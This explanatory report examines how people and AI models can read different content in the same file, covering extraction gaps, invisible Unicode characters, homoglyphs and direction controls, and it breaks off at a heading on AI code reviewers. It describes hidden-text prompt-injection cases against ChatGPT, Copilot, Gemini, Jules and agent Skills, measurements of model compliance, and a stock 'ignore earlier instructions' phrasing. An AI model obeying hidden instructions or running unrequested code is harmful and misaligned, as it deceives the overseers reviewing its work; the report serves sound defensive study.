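# When people and AI models read different content in the same file: how it happens, what it does to oversight, and what closes the gap

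## How one file gives a person and a model different content

A language model is an AI system that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. Many people now upload a contract or a spreadsheet to a chat assistant and ask for a summary, or let an agent, an AI system that takes actions with tools, read the file and act on it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) cites US survey figures showing that 40% of workers who use AI chatbots on the job have had them summarize information from documents, and about half have had them draft or edit documents.

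A person usually remains responsible for the result. In a review, this overseer reads the content and judges whether it is accurate or safe to use. In an approval, the overseer permits one action that an AI system proposes, such as a payment. In an audit, the overseer later reconstructs what the system received and did. In each case, the overseer normally looks at a screen and assumes the model had the same content.

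A person and a model can get different content from the same file because a file is a sequence of bytes, and different programs turn those bytes into what each of them reads. The human view is what a person sees when ordinary software displays the file in its default setting. The model view is the text or image data that reaches the model. A gap is a difference between the two views that matters to the task.

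### From the bytes to the screen

Li uses the example of a budget in Excel's current file format, which is stored as a compressed archive of smaller text files. One contains the cell values, another the styles, and others the links between the parts. Rendering turns a stored file into what appears on a screen or page, and content can change at every stage.

Software first decodes the bytes into code points, the numbers that Unicode, the common standard for text, assigns to characters. According to the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard, if damaged bytes can't be decoded, software usually either stops with an error or inserts a replacement character, a symbol the writer never typed.

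The next stage turns code points into glyphs, the shapes that a font draws. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the standard covers characters, and font makers decide their shapes. A lowercase "a" has many possible glyphs, and one joined glyph can represent the two characters "f" and "i". Letters from different scripts have separate code points even when they look the same, so a difference in the file can be invisible on the screen. The same plain text can also look different in two programs.

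A file can contain characters that the display omits, because some code points have no glyph. The soft hyphen, for example, marks where a word may break at the end of a line and is invisible in the middle of one. If a program lacks the font for an ordinary letter, the Unicode Consortium recommends showing a box, because a blank would suggest that the character was absent. It recommends showing nothing for joiners and most other formatting characters, since they have no shape of their own even in software that supports them.

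In the last step, layout, the application places the glyphs on a sheet, page or slide and applies its own display rules. Excel leaves out rows and sheets that the file marks as hidden, Word leaves out hidden text, and PowerPoint skips hidden slides during a slide show. Formatting also adds content. The cell with the budget total holds only a number, and its format adds the dollar sign. Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently, so there is no single view to check all the others against, and Li defines the human view relative to a particular application in its default view.

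### From the bytes to the model

A model receives text as tokens rather than glyphs. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these units, which are often pieces of words, before the model processes it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives 50 to 200 thousand tokens as the usual size of a tokenizer's vocabulary. It also reports that, until recently, models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because the word reached them in chunks. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) write in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that the tokenizer determines how data appears to a model before the model receives any of it.

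Splitting text into tokens does not in itself lose anything. OpenAI describes byte pair encoding, the method behind its own tokenizer, as reversible and lossless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that vocabularies of the common byte-level type keep 256 single-byte tokens, and that the tokenizer splits any character without its own token into its bytes. With the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a Chinese model, these fallback bytes made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian web text and 45% in Amharic. Characters therefore reach the model in different forms, but with a tokenizer of this type they all reach it, including those the screen omits, unless earlier software has removed them. Colour, size and position, which a person's reading depends on, do not enter the tokens unless something first writes them out as text.

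A plain text file can go almost directly to the tokenizer. An Office document or a PDF first needs an extractor, software that pulls text out of a file so that a model can read it. The extractor is part of the ingestion path, which is all the software between the file and the model, including converters and filters. Li distinguishes three decisions an extractor makes. Selection determines which parts of the file it reads and which it treats as visible. Interpretation determines whether it applies display rules, such as number formats. Serialization determines the order in which boxes or cells on a two-dimensional page become a single line of text. Excel, Word and PowerPoint handle these matters in their own way when they draw the page, and an extractor doesn't have to handle them the same way.

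The PDF format itself separates what a person sees from what software reads. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that drawing commands select the glyphs that appear on the page, while separate information in the file determines which characters software returns when someone searches or copies the text. The PDF standard does not require the displayed glyphs and the returned characters to match.

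Software can instead turn each page into an image for the model to read. According to *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a blog post by the software vendor Stream, Anthropic's Claude models receive the image as a grid of patches, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fine print may disappear if software shrinks a large image before the model receives it. Text extraction nevertheless dominates. Li estimates that it costs about a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a vision model read it.

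Commercial services combine these routes differently depending on the type and length of the file. OpenAI's *File inputs* says that the company's programming interface sends the model both extracted text and page images for a PDF, but only text for a Word or PowerPoint file. A chart pasted into a Word report as a picture therefore does not reach the model by that route. For spreadsheets, the forum announcement *Responses API now has expanded file input types* explains that the interface reads up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary, so the model misses any later rows and receives sentences that are not in the file. OpenAI's *Optimizing file uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* says that ChatGPT Enterprise puts some of a document's text directly into the model's input and some into a store for later search.

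A file's length can also change what the model receives. According to Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?*, Claude processes both text and visual elements in documents of up to 100 pages, but only text in documents of 101 to 1,000 pages. Adding one page to a 100-page report therefore means that Claude no longer receives the visual elements of the original pages, although those pages look the same to the person who added it.

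### The budget total

In Li's spreadsheet, the cell with the total stores 1,000,000. Excel shows $1,000 because the cell's number format divides the value by one thousand for display, a common way of presenting figures in thousands. Li ran seven extractors on a cell of this kind. Six (markitdown, openpyxl, pandas, unstructured, calamine and Docling) returned 1,000,000. Only Apache Tika applied the format and returned $1,000.

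Excel follows the format and the six extractors correctly report what the cell stores, so none of these programs has malfunctioned, and checking the extracted text against the stored value finds nothing wrong. Li tested the effect on models by asking GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 for the total due on an invoice, changing only the text each model received. With the text from markitdown, all three gave 1,000,000 in all ten trials. With text from a clean version of the document, which stored the displayed amount, all three gave $1,000 every time.

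Claude Opus 5.5 even checked the inflated total against the individual items, and they added up because the extractor had ignored the scaling in both. A model can check whether the figures it receives are consistent with each other, but that check will miss an extraction error that changes them all by the same factor.

The rest of the sheet determines which of the two totals is correct. If the column heading reads "in thousands of dollars", a person who sees $1,000 understands it as one million, the same amount the model reads. Without the heading, a manager may approve a thousand dollars while an agent prepares to pay a million. A useful definition of a gap therefore has to compare the meaning of the two views rather than their characters.

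### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming supply such a definition. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see in document D, and X(D) the set of claims in the text that an extractor produces from it. Two conditions must hold:

- Soundness: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- Completeness: X(D) omits no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

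Suppose the budget workbook also has a hidden sheet with an abandoned proposal, h, and the extractor reads it. Then X(D) = V(D) ∪ {h}, so the model receives the proposal as well as everything the person sees. Completeness holds, but soundness fails if h is relevant to the task. Suppose instead that a chart on the visible sheet contains the words "provisional figures", p, and the extractor skips text in charts. Then X(D) = V(D) \ {p}, so the model doesn't receive the warning, and completeness fails if the warning would have changed the answer.

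With the number format, V(D) contains "the total is $1,000", but X(D) contains "the total is 1,000,000". The second claim contradicts the first and replaces it, so both conditions fail.

Liu and Ming call a claim material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the facts that a summary should contain or the answer to a question, so whether a claim is material depends on the task. For example, the scaled total creates no gap when the request is for the name of the department that submitted the budget, because the answer is the same in either view. Nobody can therefore certify a file as free of gaps for every use, only for a given task, extractor and viewing application.

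Liu and Ming also apply both conditions to the model's answer, substituting it for X(D). This helps to locate a fault. If the extracted text is sound and complete but the answer is not, the model has made a mistake. If the extracted text fails either condition, even a model that reads it perfectly will mislead the overseer.

The definition is harder to apply than to state because someone has to establish what V(D) contains. V(D) covers what a person can see in the file, whether or not anyone has read it. Liu and Ming established this for their test documents by rendering them in ten PDF tools and inspecting the results by hand, which few offices would do for a routine invoice.

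### Why no instruction is necessary

Discussions of hidden content often focus on prompt injection, which is a separate problem. Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text in outside content as an instruction, although it should treat that text as data. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling any AI assistant that reads it to forward the user's e-mail. Invisible text is an obvious way to hide such a sentence, but the sentence can also appear in ordinary black type, in which case the person and the model read the same content. They can also read different content when no instruction has been injected, as with the budget spreadsheet.

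As Li points out, malware scanners, content sanitizers and prompt injection detectors look for malicious code or instructions, and the spreadsheet contains neither. Teaching a model to ignore commands in documents does not help either, because a model has to rely on the figures in a budget to answer questions about it. Liu and Ming planted only ordinary claims and answers in their PDFs, with no instructions. In several of their cases, all the text was visible on the page, but the extractor returned different characters or a different order.

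### Features with honest purposes

A gap can arise without an attacker, because most of the features that produce one exist for good reasons. The separate text information in a PDF makes search, copying and accessibility possible for fonts with unusual encodings. It predates language models, and Liu and Ming do not regard it as a defect of the format. Joiners are invisible characters that control how neighbouring letters connect in cursive scripts such as Arabic. Other invisible characters let right-to-left and left-to-right text share a line. Image descriptions in Office files, which the default view does not show, serve people who cannot see the images.

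Such features are also common. Li examined 2,229 real Office files and found speaker notes, which many extractors read but a slide show does not display, in 71% of the presentations. In 7% of the spreadsheets, a number format materially changed a displayed value. Rejecting every file with speaker notes would block most presentations, and deleting every invisible character would damage correctly written text in several scripts. To tell a harmful file from an ordinary one, a defense has to compare what the person sees with what the model receives.

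## Characters that display as nothing

A file can contain characters that don't appear on screen, and these alone can make people and AI models read different content. Unicode has many such characters, and researchers and attackers have used four families in particular to hide text from the person who opens a file.

### Why Unicode contains them

Tag characters are invisible copies of the ordinary Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. According to Microsoft, they were created to label the language of a passage, a use that has largely died out. They survive in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, each of which is a generic flag followed by tag characters that spell out the country. *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, says that the Unicode specification requires tag characters to follow an emoji, so a long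 run of them in the middle of a paragraph has no ordinary explanation.

Zero-width characters take up no room on the line. The zero-width space marks a place where a line may break in scripts that put no spaces between words, such as Thai. The joiners that Arabic needs are also zero-width. Graves (2026) points out in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that Indic scripts and emojis depend on joiners too. A family emoji, for example, is several person emojis linked by joiners.

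Variation selectors follow a character and specify which of its glyphs to display. One determines whether a heart appears as a plain black symbol or a red emoji. Others select a particular form of a Chinese character, which matters to people whose names use an unusual form.

Unicode assigns no meaning to private-use characters and reserves them for anyone who needs a symbol it lacks, such as a company logo or the icons in a website's font. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalog of attackers' techniques, says these characters typically appear blank when neither the font nor the application defines them.

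### On the screen and in the tokens

Displays skip tag characters by design. According to the emoji specification, quoted in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, software that doesn't support tag characters will show nothing for them and leave the neighbouring text unchanged. This works well for emojis, because a phone too old to support the Welsh flag shows a plain black flag without a row of meaningless boxes after it.

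In October 2024, Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* linked to a text file that appeared in a browser as two square brackets with nothing between them. A script that lists code points found twelve tag characters between the brackets, spelling the name of the blog. Some readers saw accented letters and symbols there instead, because their software had guessed the wrong text encoding, and this error made the hidden text noticeable. The linguist Mark Liberman replied that browsers would be safer if they showed tag characters as gibberish.

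A tokenizer doesn't apply display rules, so it keeps these characters like any others. *Broken-Token* (2025) explains that byte pair encoding builds its vocabulary by merging the most frequent pairs of bytes in its training text, so it needs many short tokens for unusual text. An invisible character tends to reach the model as a few rare tokens, while a common word may need only one.

A model can receive hidden characters without being able to interpret them. Tag characters are easier to interpret because each corresponds to one ordinary letter. Zero-width characters and variation selectors don't, so a message written in them needs a code that the reader has to know or work out. *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), from the security company FireTail, tested text hidden inside an emoji. According to a summary from Security Boulevard, the model detected unusual characters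 but could not decipher them until prompted to look at the raw bytes.

### Marks that survive training

Invisible characters can also protect authors. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find out whether someone has fine-tuned a model on particular documents. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, specialized collection. Before publishing the documents, the owner adds an invisible mark that leaves the visible wording unchanged. Later, the owner sends the model a passage containing the first part of the mark and checks whether the model returns the second part.

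A match could be a coincidence, so the owner picks the mark at random from K candidates and also tests the unused ones. If the model never trained on the documents, the published mark is no more likely than the others to rank high, and the probability that it ranks among the top k is at most k/K. If the owner uses 100 candidates and requires the published mark to rank first, the risk of a false accusation is at most 1%.

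Li and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on blog posts, poems and news articles. In most runs, 40 of 1,000 documents carried the mark. The test detected 96.7% of the marks that had been in the training data, and no unused mark produced a match in more than 100,000 attempts. Anyone who knows about the method can remove the mark by deleting the invisible characters. The method also changes the file's bytes, which Li and colleagues concede may be unacceptable for official electronic documents.

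In their robustness checks, the marks survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, including those used for the C4 and FineWeb collections, and ten tokenizers recognized them. The public chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out. Invisible text can therefore pass from a website into a training set, and a model can learn to reproduce it from a few dozen documents.

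### The discovery of January 2024

In January 2024 Riley Goodside, known for experiments with prompts, pasted a simple text containing a hidden instruction in tag characters into ChatGPT. ChatGPT followed the instruction and called DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make a picture. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes Embrace The Red, described the finding a few days later and published a tool that reveals text hidden this way. He reasoned that the training data must have contained tag characters. Nobody outside the companies can check that, but the experiments with marked documents show that a model can learn invisible sequences from text.

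Rehberger also saw that a model can write invisible characters as well as read them. A person who copies or forwards an answer containing them passes them on without knowing it. Someone who approves an action after reading only the visible text also approves the hidden part.

In August 2024, Rehberger published an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that used both directions. According to Graves, invisible tag characters helped to get private data out through a link. Microsoft had closed that route by the end of the month, according to a news report that Language Log cites.

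### How often models follow invisible text

Goodside had shown that a model could obey invisible text but not how often that happens. Graves measured this with 30 trivia questions. Each contained an invisible instruction to give an answer other than the correct one, so the reply showed which text the model had followed. Graves wrote the hidden instructions either in tag characters or in a code made of zero-width characters.

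The test also varied the hints the model received about the code. The first version gave none. In the second, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) named the code points present, and in the third it gave the full decoding rules. The fourth version also gave the full rules, but phrased the hidden text like a typical attack, with a command to ignore all earlier instructions. With a control version that had no hidden text, this made 270 test cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. A reply counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the visible one.

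| Model | Compliance without code tool | Compliance with code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

(A ranking elsewhere in the paper gives lower figures for the runs with the tool, such as 47.4% for Sonnet. They look like averages over the runs with and without it.)

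The tool makes such a difference because a short program can decode invisible characters into letters without error, while a model working from the tokens alone has to guess. The compliant replies typically contained such a program. An agent that can run code is therefore more exposed than a chatbot built on the same model.

The percentages in the table average over eight conditions with hidden text, and in six of those the prompt gave the model some information about the encoding. Without any hint, each model complied in at most 1.1% of cases when it had no tool and in 0 to 11% when it had one. With both the tool and hints, compliance reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

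The low figures apply to an attacker who plants text in a web page or an e-mail, since that attacker normally has no control over the system prompt. Graves treats the high figures mainly as a measure of what models can decode. They would describe a real risk only where an attacker can also write part of the model's instructions, for example through a plugin description. Even a success rate of a few percent could matter to an attacker who can send the same message thousands of times.

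The encoding mattered as much as the model. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed the zero-width code in about 70% of cases and tag characters almost never, while Claude Opus 4 followed tag characters every time and the zero-width code in 48 to 68% of cases. Graves suspects differences in tokenizers or training data, but a filter would explain the OpenAI result just as well. In August 2025, Rehberger named OpenAI as the only vendor known to have dealt with tag characters at the level of the model or its programming interface (*Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Embrace The Red). If OpenAI removes tag characters before the model receives the text, GPT-5.2's score doesn't show how the model would read them.

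The attack phrasing reduced compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. A model that has learned to distrust a stock phrase may still trust invisible text.

Newer models have replaced all five, and this behaviour can change quickly between versions. Rehberger found that Google's Gemini models began to frequently follow instructions written in tag characters only with Gemini 2.5, in 2025, because earlier versions were less capable. More capable models are not automatically safer, because a model must be able to read a hidden instruction before it can follow it.

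### What attackers have done with them

The largest documented use of tag characters contained no hidden instructions. In September 2026, Microsoft described a rule its e-mail security researchers wrote to detect messages with invisible instructions to AI assistants. The first version raised false alarms about the English, Scottish and Welsh flag emoji. After the researchers excluded those, most of the remaining hits came from e-mail security products and people testing the technique.

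Daily hits jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to over 1.3 million on 9 February. The wave lasted about three months, with up to 2.37 million messages on a weekday and almost none at weekends. About 96% of the volume came from senders whose names suggested business loans and credit.

In a sample, the researchers found single tag characters inside words such as "funding". The recipient saw the ordinary word, but a filter that searched for it did not find it, and a filter based on machine learning could receive an unfamiliar series of tokens instead. Goodside's text misled the person, who saw less than the model received, whereas here the person saw the correct text and the filter received a defective version. Under Liu and Ming's definition, the filter's text was incomplete because it lacked a word that would have affected the verdict.

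The trick seems to have helped the senders little, at least against Microsoft. Microsoft says other layers of its protection, such as sender reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages. The figure comes from the product's seller, but the reasoning behind it is plausible, because tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that using them draws attention. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that carried most of the messages, told Microsoft that its own moderation gives the same result with or without the invisible characters.

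GlassWorm, the only malware that MITRE ATT&CK lists under this technique, concealed malicious code from programmers by using invisible private-use characters, so reviewers saw blank space in their code editors. MITRE's entry, created on 22 April 2026, explains that such code can be reconstructed while a program runs, without a language model. The newsletter alvarograsso, in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, also calls GlassWorm's characters private-use, but the code points it lists are variation selectors. A scanner that looks for only one of these families will miss the other.

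MITRE adds that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, because it abuses normal features of the system. This is true of a computer that has to handle every kind of file. The operator of an AI product has an easier task, because it controls how files reach the model and can remove or flag the characters first, although removing them can damage text in scripts that need them.

There is much less evidence that criminals use invisible text to steer models. Microsoft's sample contained no instructions to an AI assistant. Rehberger looked for them in two public collections of Skills, files of written instructions that give an agent extra abilities. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, from February 2026, reports that the scan found mostly emojis, a few test cases for security scanners, and nothing that looked malicious. Neither search rules out a targeted attack, which might consist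 of one message to one company. So far, the public cases of models following invisible text come mainly from researchers' demonstrations.

In one of those demonstrations, Rehberger took a Skill from OpenAI's collection and added invisible instructions to a copy of its file about security best practices. The visible text did not change, so a careful reader would not have noticed them. When a user invoked the Skill, the agent ran the hidden command. In the recorded demonstration, the agent had permission to run commands without asking.

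### How vendors responded

Companies have disagreed about who is responsible for this problem. Rehberger says OpenAI's filter protects every application that uses its models. The filter evidently misses some invisible characters, since Li and colleagues' marks passed through ChatGPT and GPT-5.2 followed Graves's zero-width code.

Rehberger reported to Google on 22 February 2024 that hidden instructions could influence Gemini models, and Google accepted the report as a valid bug. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* reports that Google had still not fixed the weakness in the model or the programming interface in August 2025. Rehberger put invisible text into a task description on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and assigned the task to Jules, Google's coding agent. Jules added an unrequested function to the program and ran it. The plan Jules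 displayed included the extra steps, so a person who expanded it could have caught them, but the plan was approved automatically.

Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail found that invisible characters in a calendar invitation could change what Gemini told the user about the event. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, his own account under the name vict0ni, gives the example of a meeting titled "Meeting" in the calendar, to which Gemini adds that attendance is optional. Hidden text could also replace the organizer's name and the meeting link, and the recipient did not have to accept the invitation first.

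Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* says that the attack was reported to Google on 18 September 2025 and that Google replied "no action". BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reason, which was that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning tricking a person into doing something harmful. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* explains that this view makes the user responsible.

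The argument has some merit, because a false organizer or link in a calendar summary does no damage until somebody acts on it, and people receive plenty of false invitations in plain text. But the usual advice against social engineering is to look closely at the message, and here a close look shows nothing wrong. The argument does not apply to the Jules demonstration, because the agent ran the code itself. Later in 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reported that the weakness was still unfixed and that Google's new programming environment had inherited it.

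Reports conflict on whether Anthropic's Claude models are protected against tag characters. FireTail's tests, as Cybersecurity News reports them, found that Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. But Rehberger had written a month earlier that Anthropic was not known to be planning a fix, and Graves's hidden text reached Claude models through the programming interface. The most likely reason is that the tests accessed the same models in different ways. Rehberger's checks in February 2026 support this explanation. On 10 February, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consistently detected the invisible text and refused to follow it, which it had not done a week before. Rehberger could not tell whether the change was deliberate. Skills on the claude.ai website had no such protection when he checked them for the same post.

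If the model's developer does not filter out tag characters, each company that builds on the model has to do it. Amazon's coding assistant Q passed tag characters on to the Claude models it used. Rehberger reported this on 5 July 2025, and Amazon declared it resolved by 8 August without publishing an advisory, so customers had no notice that they needed the update. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* records a similar fix by Sourcegraph to its coding agent.

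GitHub has made this principle a rule for its own agents, which are supposed to receive only what the people in charge of a project can see. It tries to remove invisible characters from a task description before its Copilot agent reads it. Rehberger still got a Skill with invisible instructions to work in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model. The Skill reached the model as an instruction file, not a task description, and a filter protects only the inputs it is applied to.

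## Look-alike letters and text shown in a different order

A person and a model can also read different content even when every character in a file is visible. A letter can come from a different alphabet than it appears to, and software can display characters in a different order than the file stores them.

### One letter from another alphabet

The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical in most fonts but have separate code points. Such pairs are called homoglyphs. *Data interference* (2025), a study of errors in text collections, describes homoglyphs as characters with indistinguishable or very similar shapes but different meanings.

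In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) gives an example from Google Translate. The service correctly translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal". When a Cyrillic "a" replaced the Latin one, the word looked the same on the screen, but the service translated it as the Russian word for "father".

The translation changed because a word containing a Cyrillic letter no longer matches its usual tokens, so the tokenizer splits it into rarer pieces. Many older systems replaced anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which destroyed the information. With a byte-level tokenizer, the model at least has a chance to work out which word the writer meant.

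Homoglyphs are harder to clean up than invisible characters. Software can delete an invisible tag character and leave the visible word intact, but deleting a Cyrillic "a" leaves the word missing a letter. Blocking the letter entirely would also block Russian text. A word that mixes alphabets is a warning sign, but checking for such words misses look-alikes within a single alphabet. In July 2000, scammers registered a copy of PayPal's web address that ended in a capital "I" instead of a small "l", both Latin letters.

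How alike two characters look also depends on the font. The Unicode Consortium therefore publishes two lists, one of characters that should share a shape and a longer one of characters that people are likely to confuse. When a web address contains foreign look-alikes, many browsers now show it in a coded form so that the reader notices something odd. Boucher points out that this doesn't protect against look-alikes elsewhere, such as in the body of a document.

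### Why display order can differ from stored order

Arabic and Hebrew are written from right to left, so a line of Arabic that quotes an English phrase runs in both directions. The file stores the characters in the order they are read, and the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm determines where each one appears on the line.

The rules do not always produce the order the writer wants, so Unicode includes direction controls, which are invisible characters that set the direction of a passage. Some suggest a direction, some force one, and some keep a passage from affecting the text around it. Their effect stops at the end of the paragraph.

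Direction controls also work in text that uses only one script and doesn't need them. In another of Boucher's examples, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the file stores the digits as 4321. A translation system that received the stored text produced a French sentence with account 4321. Numbers are especially vulnerable because a reversed account number still looks plausible, while a reversed word is usually gibberish. An overseer who checks the number on the screen against the invoice will see a match, but a payment agent that reads the stored text will get a different account number.

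By 2011, long before language models became common, criminals were using direction controls to disguise the ending of a file's name, so that a harmful program sent by e-mail looked like a harmless document.

### "Bad Characters"

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of these tricks against language software. It sorts changes that a reader cannot see into four classes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. A deletion adds characters followed by a backspace code, so the display removes them but the model still receives them. It is the least practical of the four, because copying text from the screen usually omits the deleted characters.

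The researchers tested eight systems. Five were open models from Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and three were commercial services: Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Perspective, Google's tool for scoring abusive comments. The tasks were translation, detecting abuse, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and recognizing emotions. For each text, an automatic search tried up to five changes and kept those that most damaged the system's results. The search used only the systems' answers, without knowing how they worked.

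Boucher and colleagues report that a single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three could make most models practically useless. In one example, IBM's detector rated an insult 96.8% likely to be abusive, but 8.2% likely after a few deletions. With five changes, the search could make the sentence-comparison model give a chosen answer in up to 80% of attempts, compared with about a third with unaltered text. Texts prepared against Google's translator also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa, so an attacker would not need access to the system that eventually reads the text.

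Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, probably because their tokenizers discarded the characters used in the test. A defense that works against one of the four classes therefore may not work against the others.

Boucher later extended the work to search engines, using a website with altered copies of encyclopedia articles. When the search term contained the same look-alike letters as an article's title, Google listed that article on its first page of results in 97% of cases. An overseer who checks an unfamiliar name by copying it from a document into a search engine may therefore see mostly pages prepared by the document's writer. Typing the name by hand avoids this problem.

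### What current language models do

The 2021 systems were small models, each trained for one task, and their near-collapse does not carry over to today's chatbots. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) describes a "seemingly surprising robustness" in large language models given text with typing errors, shuffled letters or invisible characters. It did not test homoglyphs specifically.

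In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) replaced characters in homework questions with homoglyphs, or look-alike characters. ChatGPT and Gemini usually answered a well-known textbook problem correctly even when so many characters had been replaced that people found it hard to read. Some rarer homoglyphs still misled the chatbots. In one case, ChatGPT left a number out of the problem without noting the omission.

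Some of this robustness may come from memorization. A standard exercise asks for a proof that a nonzero rational number times an irrational number is irrational. The researchers left out the word "rational", which makes the statement false, since √2 × √2 = 2. The chatbots still called it true and proved the textbook version, restoring the missing word because they knew the exercise. This habit helps with damaged copies of familiar text, but a contract or an invoice consists largely of details that no model could have memorized, such as account numbers.

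Resistance also varies widely between open models, according to *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025).

The largest recent measurement, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tests content moderation in Chinese. It rewrites characters as their visible components or replaces components with similar shapes from other scripts. Unlike a Cyrillic "a", these changes are noticeable, but people can still read the text. Two annotators identified the original character in 99% of cases. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the original and altered versions in 176,916 paired evaluations.

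The share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable posts they flagged rose by 4.7. Since both rose, the models had not just become more lenient or more suspicious. Only 75.7% of the decisions that were correct for the original text stayed correct, yet overall accuracy fell by just 5 points, so some wrong decisions must have become right. Altering the words that made a post harmful hurt performance more than altering the words around them. For a moderator that handles millions of posts, a 6-point rise in missed harmful posts is serious, though far less severe than the failures of 2021.

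### Code that a reviewer and a compiler read differently

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. Most projects also have a second programmer read new code before accepting it. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) showed that this reviewer and the compiler can read different programs in the same file. The idea grew out of "Bad Characters", as the Cambridge researchers explained in their November 2021 announcement (Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source*).

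The attack depends on comments, which are notes for human readers that the compiler skips, and strings, which are text that the program handles as data. Most programming languages allow any character in both, including direction controls. The compiler processes characters in their stored order, regardless of the order shown on the screen. An attacker can therefore place direction controls so that part of a comment looks like working code, or working code looks like part of a comment.

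In one demonstration, the reviewer sees a line that checks whether the user is an administrator. In the stored order, that line is inside a comment, so the compiler skips it and every user is treated as an administrator. In another, the code appears to deduct money from a bank account but stops before the deduction. The displayed program is valid and sensible in both cases, so a reviewer has no reason to object.

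The attack worked in all twelve languages tested: C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go, Python, SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity. Only Solidity, a language for programs on the Ethereum blockchain, had any protection beforehand, and that protection covered only some of the direction controls. A variant uses homoglyphs to give two functions names that look the same, so a program seems to call a trusted function but calls the attacker's. This variant worked in ten of the languages, although the Rust compiler already warned about names with confusable letters from mixed alphabets.

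Ross Anderson told Krebs on Security (2021) that the discovery was bad news for projects such as Linux, which accept code from strangers and rely on people to check it. Sometimes the cursor jumps as it moves along an altered line, or the editor colors a comment as if it were code. Boucher and Anderson doubted that most developers would notice these clues, let alone investigate them.

The researchers also looked for earlier attacks. GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for direction controls opened but not closed within a comment or string, and found 7,444. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, many probably from software that inserts the characters carelessly. The rest included deliberately obscured JavaScript and a test case in a security tool, but the researchers reported no clear case of sabotage.

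### How the software industry responded

Starting in July 2021, Boucher and Anderson notified 19 companies and organizations and gave them 99 days to prepare before publication. Nine committed to a fix. Some others dismissed the report quickly because it did not resemble any known type of weakness. By the time the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, Boucher and Anderson could list these responses:

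| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Warning banner; makes direction controls visible |
| Bitbucket | Makes direction controls visible |
| GitLab, Visual Studio Code | Make direction controls and possible homoglyphs visible |
| Emacs | Highlights suspicious uses of direction controls |
| Rust compiler | Stops with an error |
| GCC compiler | Warns by default |
| LLVM compiler project | Added checks to a separate tool |
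| Java | Left the problem to code editors |

LLVM put its checks in clang-tidy, a program developers can run to look for questionable code, instead of in the compiler, for speed. One check compares names in the code against the Unicode Consortium's list of confusable characters (The LLVM Project Blog, 2022).

The Java team had a point, since its compiler handles the stored text correctly and only the display is misleading. But reviewers may use any of dozens of editors, and Boucher and Anderson favor compiler checks because they work regardless of the editor. They suggest rejecting only direction controls that a comment or string leaves open, which prevents the attack and still lets programmers write proper comments in Arabic or Hebrew.

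### Whether AI code reviewers catch it

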